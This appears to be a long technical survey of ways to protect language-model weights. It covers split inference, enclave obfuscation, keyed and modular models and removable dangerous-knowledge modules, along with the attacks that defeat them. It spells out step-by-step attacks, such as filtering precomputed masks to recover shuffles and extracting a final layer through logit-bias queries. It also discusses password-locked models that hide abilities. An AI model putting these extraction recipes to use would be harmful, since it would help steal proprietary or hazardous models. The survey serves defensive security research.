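Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at the prime 101, as hours do at 12, and a is (2, 1) and r is (40, 75). The device receives a + r, which is (42, 76), and returns (67, 34). The server subtracts Er, which is (66, 35), and gets (1, −1). Adding Ka, which is (30, 30), gives (31, 29), as before. Because of the wrapping, a + r is equally likely to be any pair of numbers from 0 to 100, whatever a is. Without wrapping, a very large sum would be evidence that a is large.

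### What Microsoft proved

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal proofs. Its first theorem covers a network made only of layers of the form f(Wa), where the model's owner has split every layer. If the device follows the protocol, the device's owner learns nothing from the exchange beyond the request, the final answer and the weights already on the device. The proof replaces every masked message with random numbers and shows that the device's owner couldn't tell the difference, even with unlimited computing power.

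The theorem needs several conditions:

- The server draws every mask uniformly at random and never reuses one.
- The prime is large enough that no true result wraps around.
- The server leaks nothing by other routes, such as timing or a weak random number generator.
- The split is "safe", meaning that someone with the exposed weights and an account can't build a better copy than someone with only an account.

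The last condition is the difficult one because it assumes most of what an owner would want to know. Refael and colleagues propose it as a hypothesis about all language models and support it with experiments. The proof shows that the traffic between the machines won't reveal K, but it doesn't show whether a thief can do without K.

A second theorem deals with a device that returns false results. For each layer, the server prepares a list of random numbers, z, and computes zE in advance. It then checks that z times the device's answer equals zE times the masked input, which takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication. With a prime of about two billion and one check per layer, a false result in a network of 224 layers would go undetected less than once in nine million attempts.

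Some versions of SLIP reduce overhead by splitting only some of the layers, which weakens the protection. The device runs the unsplit layers by itself, so it has to receive their real inputs. If a single split layer sits between two unsplit ones, the device has both its input and its output, and a thief can solve for K as if there were no mask. A long run of split layers hides everything inside the run, but a thief still gets the exact activations at both ends, which are ideal for training substitute layers.

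### How useless the remainder is

Refael and colleagues measured the damage in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. They tested Llama2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small on text from Wikipedia. Each model is a stack of blocks that each hold several matrices. For some types of matrix, removing fewer than ten components from one matrix in one block raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands. Skipping whole blocks did more harm near the input than near the output, which fits what Huang and colleagues found when they hid layers.

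The exposed part is nearly worthless when it is first stolen. To test whether training could restore its performance, Refael and colleagues fine-tuned the exposed part of Phi-2 on the Alpaca instruction dataset, using LoRA for ten passes. They tried five splits, plus a network with random weights for comparison. All the exposed models started at the level of random guessing. Training restored more performance when a split exposed more of the model, but splits that exposed between 92 and 97.5 percent of the weights still resisted recovery.

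This attack used few resources and a small, general dataset, and a thief could probably do better. The geometry that defeats the one-component version also offers a shortcut. If 50 components are missing from a square matrix, their directions must all lie at right angles to the thousands the thief can see. That leaves only 50 dimensions on each side, so the thief can describe K with a 50 × 50 table, or 2,500 numbers. Seventy such matrices have 175,000 unknown numbers, which is very few to train by the standards of language models. Rounding the exposed weights would make the missing directions harder to determine exactly, and rectangular matrices reveal less about them. Still, an owner should try this shortcut before relying on the split, because ordinary LoRA training does not use the geometry.

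If the owner fine-tuned a public model, the thief can also take the missing pieces from that public model, as with hidden layers. The thief does this by adding the 50 largest components of each public matrix to the exposed weights.

### What the split costs

Refael and colleagues calculated SLIP's delay and did not measure it on real machines. They treated Llama2-7B as a simple stack of 224 square matrices, with 70 of them split, and estimated the time to process a 32-token prompt:

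| Part of the work | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the device | 150.34 ms |
| Arithmetic on the server | 0.66 ms |
| Moving data between them | 71.31 ms |
| Total | 222.31 ms |

By this estimate the server does only 1.5 percent of the arithmetic, but the figure for moving data is much too low. It includes the 35-millisecond network delay once, although each of the 70 split layers needs its own exchange. If 35 milliseconds covers a round trip, 70 of them take 2.45 seconds. Sending about 18.5 million activations of four bytes each would take another three seconds at the assumed 25 megabytes per second. Communication would therefore take between five and six seconds for the prompt and about two and a half for every later token.

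The 1.5 percent estimate for the server's share is also doubtful. About half of it is for mixing masks from 50 noise vectors, and it excludes computing Er. The proof requires a new mask each time, and each new mask requires a full multiplication by E. For 70 of 224 equal-sized matrices, these multiplications make up 31 percent of the model's arithmetic. The server can do them overnight, when computing is cheap, but counting them raises its share of the total to about a third.

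Refael and colleagues point out that an enclave inside the device would avoid most of the network delay. But the enclave would need masks, and it cannot prepare them nearly as fast as the model uses them.

### Disguising the weights instead

In principle, cryptography could let people run a program without learning how it works, but it takes too much computation and storage to use on a language model. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate for a trivial program that checks whether 32 bits are all ones. Protecting it takes 23.5 minutes, the protected program takes up 11.6 gigabytes, and each run takes 77 seconds.

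Practical designs use weaker disguises. The owner alters each weight matrix W, gives the altered version to the graphics processor, and has an enclave correct the results. Adding a matrix R of random numbers to W would be safest, but to correct the result for input X, the enclave would have to compute XR, which takes as much work as computing XW directly. A useful disguise must be easy for the enclave to undo, so it needs some regular structure, and an attacker can look for that structure.

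Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, went through seven published designs and found only four kinds of disguise:

| What the owner does to the matrix | How the enclave undoes it | A design that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the columns | Puts the results back in order | TransLinkGuard |
| Multiplies columns by secret numbers | Divides by the same numbers | Soter |
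| Changes a small share of the entries | Subtracts the effect of the changes | NNSplitter |
| Adds the product of two thin matrices | Subtracts two cheap multiplications | LoRO |

They also prove that any computationally practical combination of the four, in any order and with any number of repeats, reduces to a single formula, (W + S + L)DΠ. S is a matrix with few nonzero entries, L is the product of the thin matrices, D multiplies and Π shuffles. An owner therefore gains little by adding more layers of the same disguises, and an attack on the general formula threatens every design built from them.

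### Masks from a small stock

A disguise can also fail because of how the enclave hides its own work. In TransLinkGuard, the enclave shuffles some activations to match the shuffled weights. Anyone watching the data go in and out could work out the shuffle, so the enclave first adds a random mask and later subtracts the mask's effect from the result.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* measured the delay from generating fresh masks for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B. The enclave took over 70 milliseconds per layer to compute one mask's effect, or more than two seconds per token. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the reply took 187 seconds to appear. A designer can cut that wait to 3.61 seconds by storing ten noise vectors with their effects and mixing them in random proportions to make each new mask. The stored vectors and effects take up only 0.7 megabytes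 per layer.

But every mask is now a mixture of the same ten vectors. The thief controls the graphics processor and so chooses what the enclave receives, which makes this attack possible:

1. The thief sends the enclave a list of zeros. What comes back is pure noise, in shuffled order.
2. After ten or so repeats, the thief knows every direction the noise can take and can filter all of them out.
3. The thief sends a list with a single 1 in it. With the noise gone, the output shows where the shuffle moved that position.
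4. The thief repeats this for every other position, which reveals the whole shuffle, and then moves on to the next layer.

The attack failed completely with fewer than ten noise samples and always succeeded with ten or more. The times are for one layer:

| Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
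| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, recovering all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours on a single processor thread. The recovered model scored 82.34 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. A thief would also have a faster model than paying customers, since the recovered model produced 240 tokens per second and the protected version produced 18.

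The experiments attacked simulations of the protocol, and it is unclear whether anyone runs TransLinkGuard with a fixed stock of masks. The study argues that designers would have to use one to make the protocol fast enough. It lists SLIP among the designs that use masks this way but did not attack it. If a version of SLIP mixed its masks from 50 stored vectors, as the delay estimate seems to assume, it would probably have the same weakness, and Jain and colleagues' proof would no longer apply.

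A larger stock of vectors slows the attack only in proportion to its size, and a 128-megabyte enclave can hold at most about 56 vectors per layer. Using a random selection from the stock for each mask didn't help either. The enclave could check for suspicious inputs, such as long runs of zeros, which might make the attack harder but wouldn't remove the flaw.

A design withstands this attack if it uses each mask only once. A trusted server could prepare the masks and send their effects to the enclave, but the device would then need a network connection. For LLaMA-3 8B, the server would have to send about half a megabyte per token, or some 260 megabytes for a 500-token reply, even if the enclave generated the masks itself from a short shared code. The server would also have to do roughly a quarter of the model's arithmetic.

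### Which disguises come off

The other weakness is in the disguised weights. Each column of a matrix is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Shuffling changes the order of the arrows and multiplying changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions, and fine-tuning barely does. If the owner started from a public model, each disguised column therefore still points in almost the same direction as its counterpart in that model. Unrelated columns with hundreds of entries are usually nearly perpendicular, so the correct match is easy to identify.

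*Game of Arrows* (2025) used this to build an attack called ArrowMatch and tested it on four language models and five kinds of disguise. It also proposed a stronger design, ArrowCloak, which adds a thin-matrix disguise to turn the arrows before shuffling and scaling them.

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, broke ArrowCloak after about a year, because it works on the general formula that ArrowCloak follows. Many designs replace the disguise every few requests so that an attacker can't collect much evidence about any one version. Collapse exploits this by comparing several versions. The weights underneath stay the same in each, so the attacker can separate them from the disguise.

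Collapse first requires working out which columns correspond in two shuffled versions. The attacker takes 32 columns from each and counts how many independent directions the 64 columns span. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, and each version's added matrix has two directions of its own, the count is 36. Each column in the second set with no counterpart in the first raises the count by one, up to 64. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 36, then uses the same test to pair them one at a time.

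Four matched versions are enough for the attacker to calculate and subtract the added thin-matrix part. The attacker then restores the original column order by comparing directions with the public model, and looks for entries far from their public values, which are probably the ones the owner altered. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the result on a set of the protected model's answers that is less than 1 percent of the size of that model's original training set.

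Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT-Base, ViT-Base (an image classifier) and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. It accurately copied models that the earlier designs were meant to protect. All four models are small, and the attack's last stage relies on a public model related to the protected one as a reference for the column order and the altered entries.

To resist Collapse, a disguise has to mix columns so that no column in the exposed matrix is a copy of a single original. Zhou and colleagues propose two such disguises, one that blends a few columns at a time and another that works on rows and columns at once. Against these, the attacker's copy of the model was on average no more accurate than one built from the model's answers alone. But they tested the disguises only against the existing version of Collapse, and don't claim that either would withstand an attack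 designed for it. *SLIM* (2026) also mixes and shuffles the weights, and passes the disguised activations through several layers in a row so that the enclave is needed less often. ArrowCloak was broken quickly, which is a good reason to wait for independent attacks before trusting SLIM or the two disguises from Zhou and colleagues.

### Pieces that stop fitting together

Replacing a matrix's disguise makes theft easier if one attacker can collect several versions of that matrix, but it can help protect the model if the attacker has trouble collecting all the matrices. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) considers a large model that many volunteers train and run together over the internet. Each volunteer's machine holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers. The volunteers hope to earn money from the finished model, which only works if none of them can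 get a complete copy.

A thief could join, copy a stage, leave, and rejoin under another name until they had every stage. Long and colleagues defend against this by repeatedly changing the stages in ways that cancel out. For example, if the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 5, together they multiply by 30. Changing the first to 12 and the second to 2.5 gives the same result. But if a thief copied the first stage before the change and the second after it, the copied stages would multiply by 6 and 2.5, giving 15 instead of 30.

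In the real system, the stages use a random invertible matrix T in place of the number 2. The first of two neighbouring stages multiplies its last matrix by T, the second multiplies its first matrix by T⁻¹, and both delete T. These changes accumulate, so to join pieces from different times, a thief needs the product of all the Ts used in between, which nobody has kept. Newcomers have to wait two steps before joining, so a thief can't leave one stage and join the next before the change takes effect.

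Long and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. After 10,000 changes, perplexity had moved by less than 0.01 when the models used 32-bit numbers. Less precise numbers need extra care to stop rounding errors from growing. These are the costs, with a change every 30 seconds during use:

| Overhead | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3% | 1.6% |
| Graphics memory | 10% | Under 1% |
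| Bandwidth | 0.1% | Not given |

They also tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched pieces by training it further. This took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch, so a thief would save at most 40 percent of them, as with the invented System B. This is one of the strongest results for any split so far, but the models were small, and a better repair method might need fewer tokens.

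The chance that a thief collects a matching set depends heavily on how many copies of each stage are running at once. Long and colleagues estimate it as (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where T is now the number of changes, p is the thief's share of the machines, R is the number of copies and S is the number of stages. In an invented example, a network has 20 stages and 1,000 machines, five of which the thief controls. With ten copies of each stage, the chance over a million changes, or nearly a year, is about one in 30 billion. With 40 copies, the formula gives a number far above one, so the thief would almost certainly succeed. Such a network serves more users by running more copies, so it would become less secure as it grew more popular.

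The estimate may also be too optimistic for a model that has finished training. Its underlying weights are then fixed, so a thief who copies the same stage twice could compare the copies and calculate the change between them. If the thief also holds each pair of neighbouring stages at the same time at some point during the year, they should be able to join the pieces pair by pair, which is far easier than obtaining all 20 stages at once. Long and colleagues conclude that direct attacks have impractical requirements and are easy to defend against, and they suggest restricting each participant to one stage. But enforcing this restriction requires recognising participants, and the thief in their scenario keeps returning under new names.

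A company could use the same method on its own servers. If an intruder can smuggle out only a small fraction of the weights each month without raising an alarm, constantly changing the weights would leave the intruder with fragments that don't match. This would not protect against an intruder who can copy every server within the same 30 seconds.

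## Secret keys and withheld modules

In most of the designs so far, the owner takes a finished model and chooses a part worth hiding. An owner can instead plan the split before training, so that one ability depends on a part that is easy to withhold. That part is either a module (a separate group of weights) or a secret key of a few kilobytes. With a key, the owner can publish every weight and still withhold the ability.

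### A password in the prompt

The simplest key is a password that the user types along with the request. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how well auditors could uncover hidden abilities. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

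Unlocking the model without a password was usually easy. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject also tended to unlock the others, even when each subject had its own password. Without demonstrations, rewarding the model for correct answers often worked too, but less well for mathematics, because the locked model got so few answers right that there was little to reward.

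A password-locked model still contains all of the locked ability, so fine-tuning only has to train the model to use it without the password. In a test with a tiny model, Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock in from the start of training instead of adding it later. Unlocking the model then took two to four times as many demonstrations, but the number was still small.

### A key that rearranges the weights

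*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies a secret key to a model's weights instead of its prompt. Anyone can download one of the paper's Tiered Language Models and run it as an ordinary model, which the paper calls the public configuration. The key is a list of positions to swap, covering about 5 percent of the weights. A user who makes the swaps gets a second model, the keyed configuration, which contains the same weights in a different arrangement.

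Each swap exchanges two whole attention heads or two whole neurons, always from different layers. An attention head lets a token draw on the tokens before it. A neuron has one row of weights that reads the layer's input and one column that writes the result. Swapping two neurons within a layer would not change the layer's output, because the layer adds up its neurons' results and the order of addition doesn't matter.

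An owner can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5 percent of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 50.8 percent. They therefore trained both configurations together from the beginning, in two stages.

The first stage uses only public text, and both configurations learn to predict it. Call the weights that the key moves S and all the others R. L(public) and L(keyed) are the two configurations' prediction errors. A gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce an error, and the two groups of weights follow different ones:

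- S follows the gradient of L(keyed) alone.
- R follows the gradient of ½L(public) + ½L(keyed).

The public configuration still runs the weights in S, but its training does not affect how they change, so it learns to rely on R. Later changes to S then have little effect on its performance.

The second stage adds the private ability. Training freezes R and adjusts only S to reduce L(private) + 0.1 × D. L(private) is the keyed configuration's error on the private data, and D measures how far the public configuration's predictions on ordinary text have drifted since the end of the first stage.

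Training both configurations at every step would roughly double the computation. Training the keyed configuration only every 20th step worked nearly as well and added 5 percent. The public configuration also needed about 6 percent more steps to match an ordinary model, so the total overhead is around 11 percent.

The key for a model with 180 million weights could fit into 5.85 kilobytes. A LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) that learned Spanish about as well takes up 3 megabytes, some 560 times as much. For a model with 100 billion weights, El Feghali and colleagues estimate 266 kilobytes for the key and 1.9 gigabytes for the adapter. These key sizes assume perfect compression, and the actual key files were larger.

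### What the key unlocked

El Feghali and colleagues tested the method on models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They first trained the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed configuration steadily improved at predicting Spanish text, while the public configuration did not improve at all. The two configurations stayed about equally good at English.

They also trained the larger model on the Alpaca instruction dataset and had another language model judge the answers. Within 500 steps, the keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50 percent to over 85 percent, while the public configuration's fell to about 15 percent. Since the two rates add up to about 100 percent, the judge was probably comparing the configurations with each other. If so, the key makes a large difference, but the scores don't measure how well the model follows instructions by any outside standard.

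The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

Another version of the smaller model had three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, and each higher key also unlocked the languages below it. Adding the three languages barely changed how well the public configuration predicted English.

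### Attacks on the key

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks, all aimed at the biographies. In the first, an attacker without the key fine-tuned the public configuration on half of the biographies. The model learned about those 200 people but recalled nothing about the other 200, even after 100 passes through the data. It also learned the first half no faster than models that had never seen any of the biographies. These results are good evidence that the public configuration has no access to the stored facts.

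The second attacker had part of the key. When the attacker applied a random selection of the correct swaps, accuracy stayed near zero until the selection included more than 90 percent of them.

The third looked for the units that the key moves. After the private training, the moved neurons tended to have smaller weights than other neurons. A simple detector, given the number of moved units, reached an F1 score of about 54 percent, where 100 percent would mean finding every moved unit and nothing else. The attacker would still have to work out which unit swaps with which.

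A 5.85-kilobyte key is about 48,000 bits long, too long to find by trying every possibility, but having many possible keys doesn't by itself make a system secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand for fun, because a partly correct key produces partly readable text.

It matters a lot whether a partly correct swap list gives an attacker any sign of progress. Accuracy on the biographies is a poor signal, since the model either names the right salary or doesn't. But the keyed configuration also predicts ordinary English well, so an attacker could try swaps, starting with the neurons that have small weights, and keep those that reduce the error on English text. This may not work, because the error might fall only once nearly all the swaps are in place. El Feghali and colleagues did not try a structured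 search for the swaps. They name two other untested approaches, studying the model's activations and combining weight statistics with knowledge of the task. They offer no cryptographic proof.

They contrast their result with the password-locked models, which a few demonstrations could unlock. But Greenblatt and colleagues mostly hid skills, and different good programs can demonstrate the same skill. Invented biographies have no pattern, so knowing 200 salaries doesn't help anyone guess the other 200. A fairer comparison would hide the same biographies behind a password and repeat the attack.

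### Teaching the skill again

An attacker who wants a general skill may not need the key. Alpaca, for example, is a public dataset, so anyone could fine-tune the public configuration of a Tiered Language Model on the same examples.

El Feghali and colleagues trained an ordinary model with 180 million weights, which had no Spanish hidden in it, on 2 billion tokens of public Spanish text. It learned to predict Spanish about as well as the keyed configuration did from the same text. They didn't repeat the experiment with the public configuration, but there is no obvious reason why it would do much worse.

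Teaching Spanish to the larger model took about 10 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, which costs roughly $240 at $3 per processor-hour. The original training took three and a half days, or about $2,000. An attacker would pay about as much as the owner did to add Spanish and would get everything else for free. A keyed model is therefore another case of System A when the protected skill is one that anyone can teach from public data.

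By contrast, fine-tuning can't restore the biographies, because no public text contains them. An attacker has to find the key or get the facts through someone who has the key. The experiments give much stronger support for using a key to protect private facts than for using one to protect a general skill. They give even less support for protecting a dangerous skill, because the models were too small to test that.

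### When the key leaks

A key this small is easy to steal. The smaller model's key would fill a few printed pages, and sending it out would not trigger the limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends for weights.

Every authorised user of a tier has the same key, because everyone has the same weights. If the key leaks, anyone who gets it can unlock any downloaded copy, and the owner can't tell from the key who leaked it. The owner can't revoke the key either. Releasing a new model with a new key would mean repeating the joint training, and anyone with the old key could still unlock the old weights.

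An intruder might be able to work out the key without finding the key file. The keyed configuration contains the same numbers as the published one in a different order, so someone who copies the rearranged weights from the memory of an authorised user's machine could compare them with the published weights and work out the swaps.

An owner who encrypts a model's weights can give different users different keys. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts the neurons that matter most for each task, and each customer's key decrypts only the tasks that customer may use. The neurons that remain locked drop out of the model. Accuracy on locked tasks stayed below 25 percent, and accuracy on permitted tasks fell by no more than 2 percent. The owner can grant a new permission by sending a few bytes, but revoking one is harder because a customer who has already decrypted a neuron can keep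 a readable copy or pass it on. *SECNEURON* is also not designed to stop customers whose keys together cover every task from assembling the full model.

### Modules that data owners can withdraw

Withholding a module gives its owner more control, because outsiders never receive the weights that contain the ability. Ai2, an American research institute, designed FlexOlmo for organisations that want to improve a shared model without handing over their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router decides which of several subnetworks, or experts, process each token.

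Each organisation trains an expert on its own data, alongside a fixed copy of the same public model. This keeps the experts compatible, so Ai2 can combine them without further joint training. Anyone running the combined model can include or leave out each expert. According to *FlexOlmo* (2025), adding the experts improved on the public model by an average of 41 percent. The conference version, *FlexOLMo*, covers 31 tests and models with up to 37 billion weights. Ai2 (2025) quotes the assurance that a data owner can opt out later "without any major damage".

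At least one outside project, Danish Foundation Models, has based its architecture on FlexOlmo, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). The project develops open models for the Danish language.

FlexOlmo is meant to give data owners control, and its makers don't present it as a defence against theft. It could still serve as one if an organisation kept its expert on its own server. A thief who took the rest would then have a working model without the expert trained on that organisation's data. However, because experts can be trained separately, the thief could train a replacement on similar data and plug it in. As with TEESlice, the protection depends on how hard the private data are to match.

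### Training dangerous knowledge into a removable part

In FlexOlmo, each module learns from a separate dataset. Gradient routing creates a similar separation within a single training run by controlling which weights each piece of text can change. If only one small part of the network learns from virology papers, the developer can delete that part before publishing the model and keep the complete version on a server.

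*Beyond Data Filtering* tested this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In each block of layers, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the model ran with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learned to work without them. The remaining articles, whose labels the researchers treated as uncertain, could change all the weights. After training, they deleted the reserved weights.

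They then fine-tuned the model on a half-and-half mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. For comparison, they did the same with models that had lost their biology in other ways:

| How the model lost its biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Training without biology articles | 85 million |
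| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million |

Relearning the deleted knowledge took as much training as teaching a model that had never seen the data. A removable part can't do much better, since deleting it can't leave a model knowing less than one that was never taught. Relearning took about two thirds as much biology text as Wikipedia had supplied to the original training set. Biology text made up half of the retraining mix, and the whole mix had only about 5 percent as many tokens as the original training set, so a thief who had the text would still save most of the cost of training. The method also makes training about 5 to 6 percent less efficient.

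Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained one model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model's owner could switch on any combination of modules for each customer. Producing five versions by filtering the data would have required training five models, so the single run used a fifth of the computing.

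In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and the removal was more thorough in larger models. Removal also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the attack was weak. The attack used about half a million tokens, while the model with 800 million weights had originally learned from about 40 million on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge, as it would with filtered models.

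Removable modules have a clear advantage over filtering when the labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels on only half of the text. They scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model needs to predict the removed subjects equally well. The filtered model scored 0.85, because it had learned the subjects from the unlabelled half. The model with removable modules scored 0.60 after those modules were removed.

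The likely reason is that once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that module too. *Beyond Data Filtering* measured this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, including 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the Spanish module was deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about a million tokens of it.

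Most of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and both studies measured knowledge by how well a model predicts text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied the method to models with up to 32 billion weights, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Roland and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether the separation survives when a developer then trains the model to follow instructions.

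### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on three large, already trained models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer of a mixture-of-experts model. Each starts as a copy of an existing expert that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and the model processes ordinary text without them. The developer then removes the new experts and applies light unlearning to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

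These are the scores of Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, on the hazardous-biology questions in WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25 percent:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% |
| New experts removed, then unlearning | 32.4% |
| The same, with the experts put back | 80.8% |
| Experts removed after the developer's fine-tuning | 42.8% |
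| Experts removed before anyone's fine-tuning | 63.0% |

As the fourth row shows, putting the experts back restored nearly everything the model had lost without them, which helps an owner who wants to host the full model. The public version scored about five points lower on MMLU than the original model, with most of the loss in biology and health.

The last two rows show the model after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material. The researchers emphasise the 42.8 percent, which applies when the developer fine-tunes the complete model and removes the experts afterwards. The 63.0 percent comes from fine-tuning the public version, which is all an outsider has, so it is the relevant figure for theft or misuse. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology restored about 60 percent of what the removal had taken away,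 and a thief with hazardous text could presumably recover more. Hacking knowledge returned less readily, with the score on the corresponding cybersecurity questions rising from 28.2 to 35.9 percent, compared with 57.6 for the original model.

The unlearning step must therefore have suppressed much of the biology in the public version without removing it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered data did not acquire this knowledge when fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. REX takes far less compute than training a new model, and it did better in the same test than ordinary unlearning, which ended at 78.8 percent. But if an owner wants the published part to lack the knowledge altogether, the evidence so far favours separating that knowledge during the original training.

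## Copying the hosted part through its own answers

An owner who withholds a module or key usually still wants customers to use the ability it provides. Each answer from the hosted system is a sample of what the withheld part does. A customer can save each question and answer as a training example, and someone with enough examples can train a substitute without breaking into anything.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish two goals for such a copy: fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the original for every input, and accuracy, where it only has to do about as well at some task. Attacks aimed at fidelity have recovered a single layer of commercial language models, while imitation, which aims for accuracy, has gone much further.

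### Recovering a layer exactly

A language model's last layer multiplies a list h of d activations by a weight matrix W, giving one score for every token in the vocabulary (z = Wh). The vocabulary is much larger than d. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a d of 4,096 to 8,192.

Because of this difference in size, the layer's outputs reveal d, the number of activations. Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and only two activations. Each list of four scores is then h₁ times W's first column plus h₂ times its second. Two unrelated prompts will usually give two independent lists, and every later list is a mixture of those two. In a model with 2,048 activations, the mixtures start with the 2,049th prompt. An outsider can therefore find d by sending random prompts until a new list is a mixture of earlier ones, then counting the independent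 lists.

The outsider can also learn most of W from the same lists. Placed side by side as columns, they form a matrix Q = WH, where H holds the unknown activations. Singular value decomposition, which SLIP uses to split matrices, rewrites Q as UΣVᵀ. Only the first d singular values are large, and the corresponding columns of UΣ equal WG for some unknown d × d matrix G. This gives the outsider the last layer with its columns mixed together. The outsider can't determine G completely from the answers, because some changes to W are canceled by matching changes in the layers below.

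In practice, no service returned all the scores. OpenAI gave customers log probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let them add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed all four into the top five alongside an unbiased reference token R. A token's log probability is its score minus a term that is the same for the whole vocabulary, so that term disappears when one is subtracted from another:

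zᵢ − z_R = (log probability of i) − (log probability of R) − B

Each query gave four more scores, and enough queries gave the full list for a prompt. OpenAI allowed the team to try this on five of its models:

| Model | Activations (d) | Cost of finding d | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
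| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Kept secret at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Kept secret at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of d were right. After the team corrected for G, the numbers in the two extracted layers were typically off by 0.0005 to 0.0007. In tests on open models, a random layer was off by about 0.02.

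OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues found the attack about ten times cheaper when a customer could use both the bias and the log probabilities, so a provider can greatly raise its cost by forbidding the combination. With the bias alone, their best method needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing the bias would stop this attack, but some developers use it to keep a model's output within a fixed format or to adjust its style.

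The stolen layer isn't worth much by itself. In the largest of those LLaMA models, it would hold about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, and no obvious way to reach the layers below, whose calculations aren't linear. Researchers have extracted whole networks exactly, but only small ones of a simple type, partly by changing an input very slightly and measuring how the output changes, which can't be done with words.

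Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness in 2024. It is unclear whether anyone has since recovered a second layer of a commercial model. The large extraction efforts that have become public since then targeted text rather than weights.

### From copying style to copying skill

Distillation goes back to 2015, when three Google researchers wanted to compress an unwieldy group of models into one, according to Quanta Magazine. Training at the time treated all wrong answers as equally bad. A teacher model's probabilities also show which wrong answers are closer to right, for example that a picture of a wolf looks more like a dog than a bus. Most commercial services don't give out full probabilities, so a copier has to train a student model on text, and how much the student can learn depends on what the text contains.

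The copies made in 2023 learned from finished answers. Stanford's Alpaca used 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model and cost about $500. Vicuna used 70,000 ChatGPT conversations and cost about $300. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested copies of this kind and found that they mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Human raters often liked the copies' answers as much as ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge and problem solving the copies improved little outside the subjects their examples covered.

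Tone and layout are visible in every answer, so a few thousand answers are enough to learn them, but a bare answer such as "42" doesn't show how to work it out.

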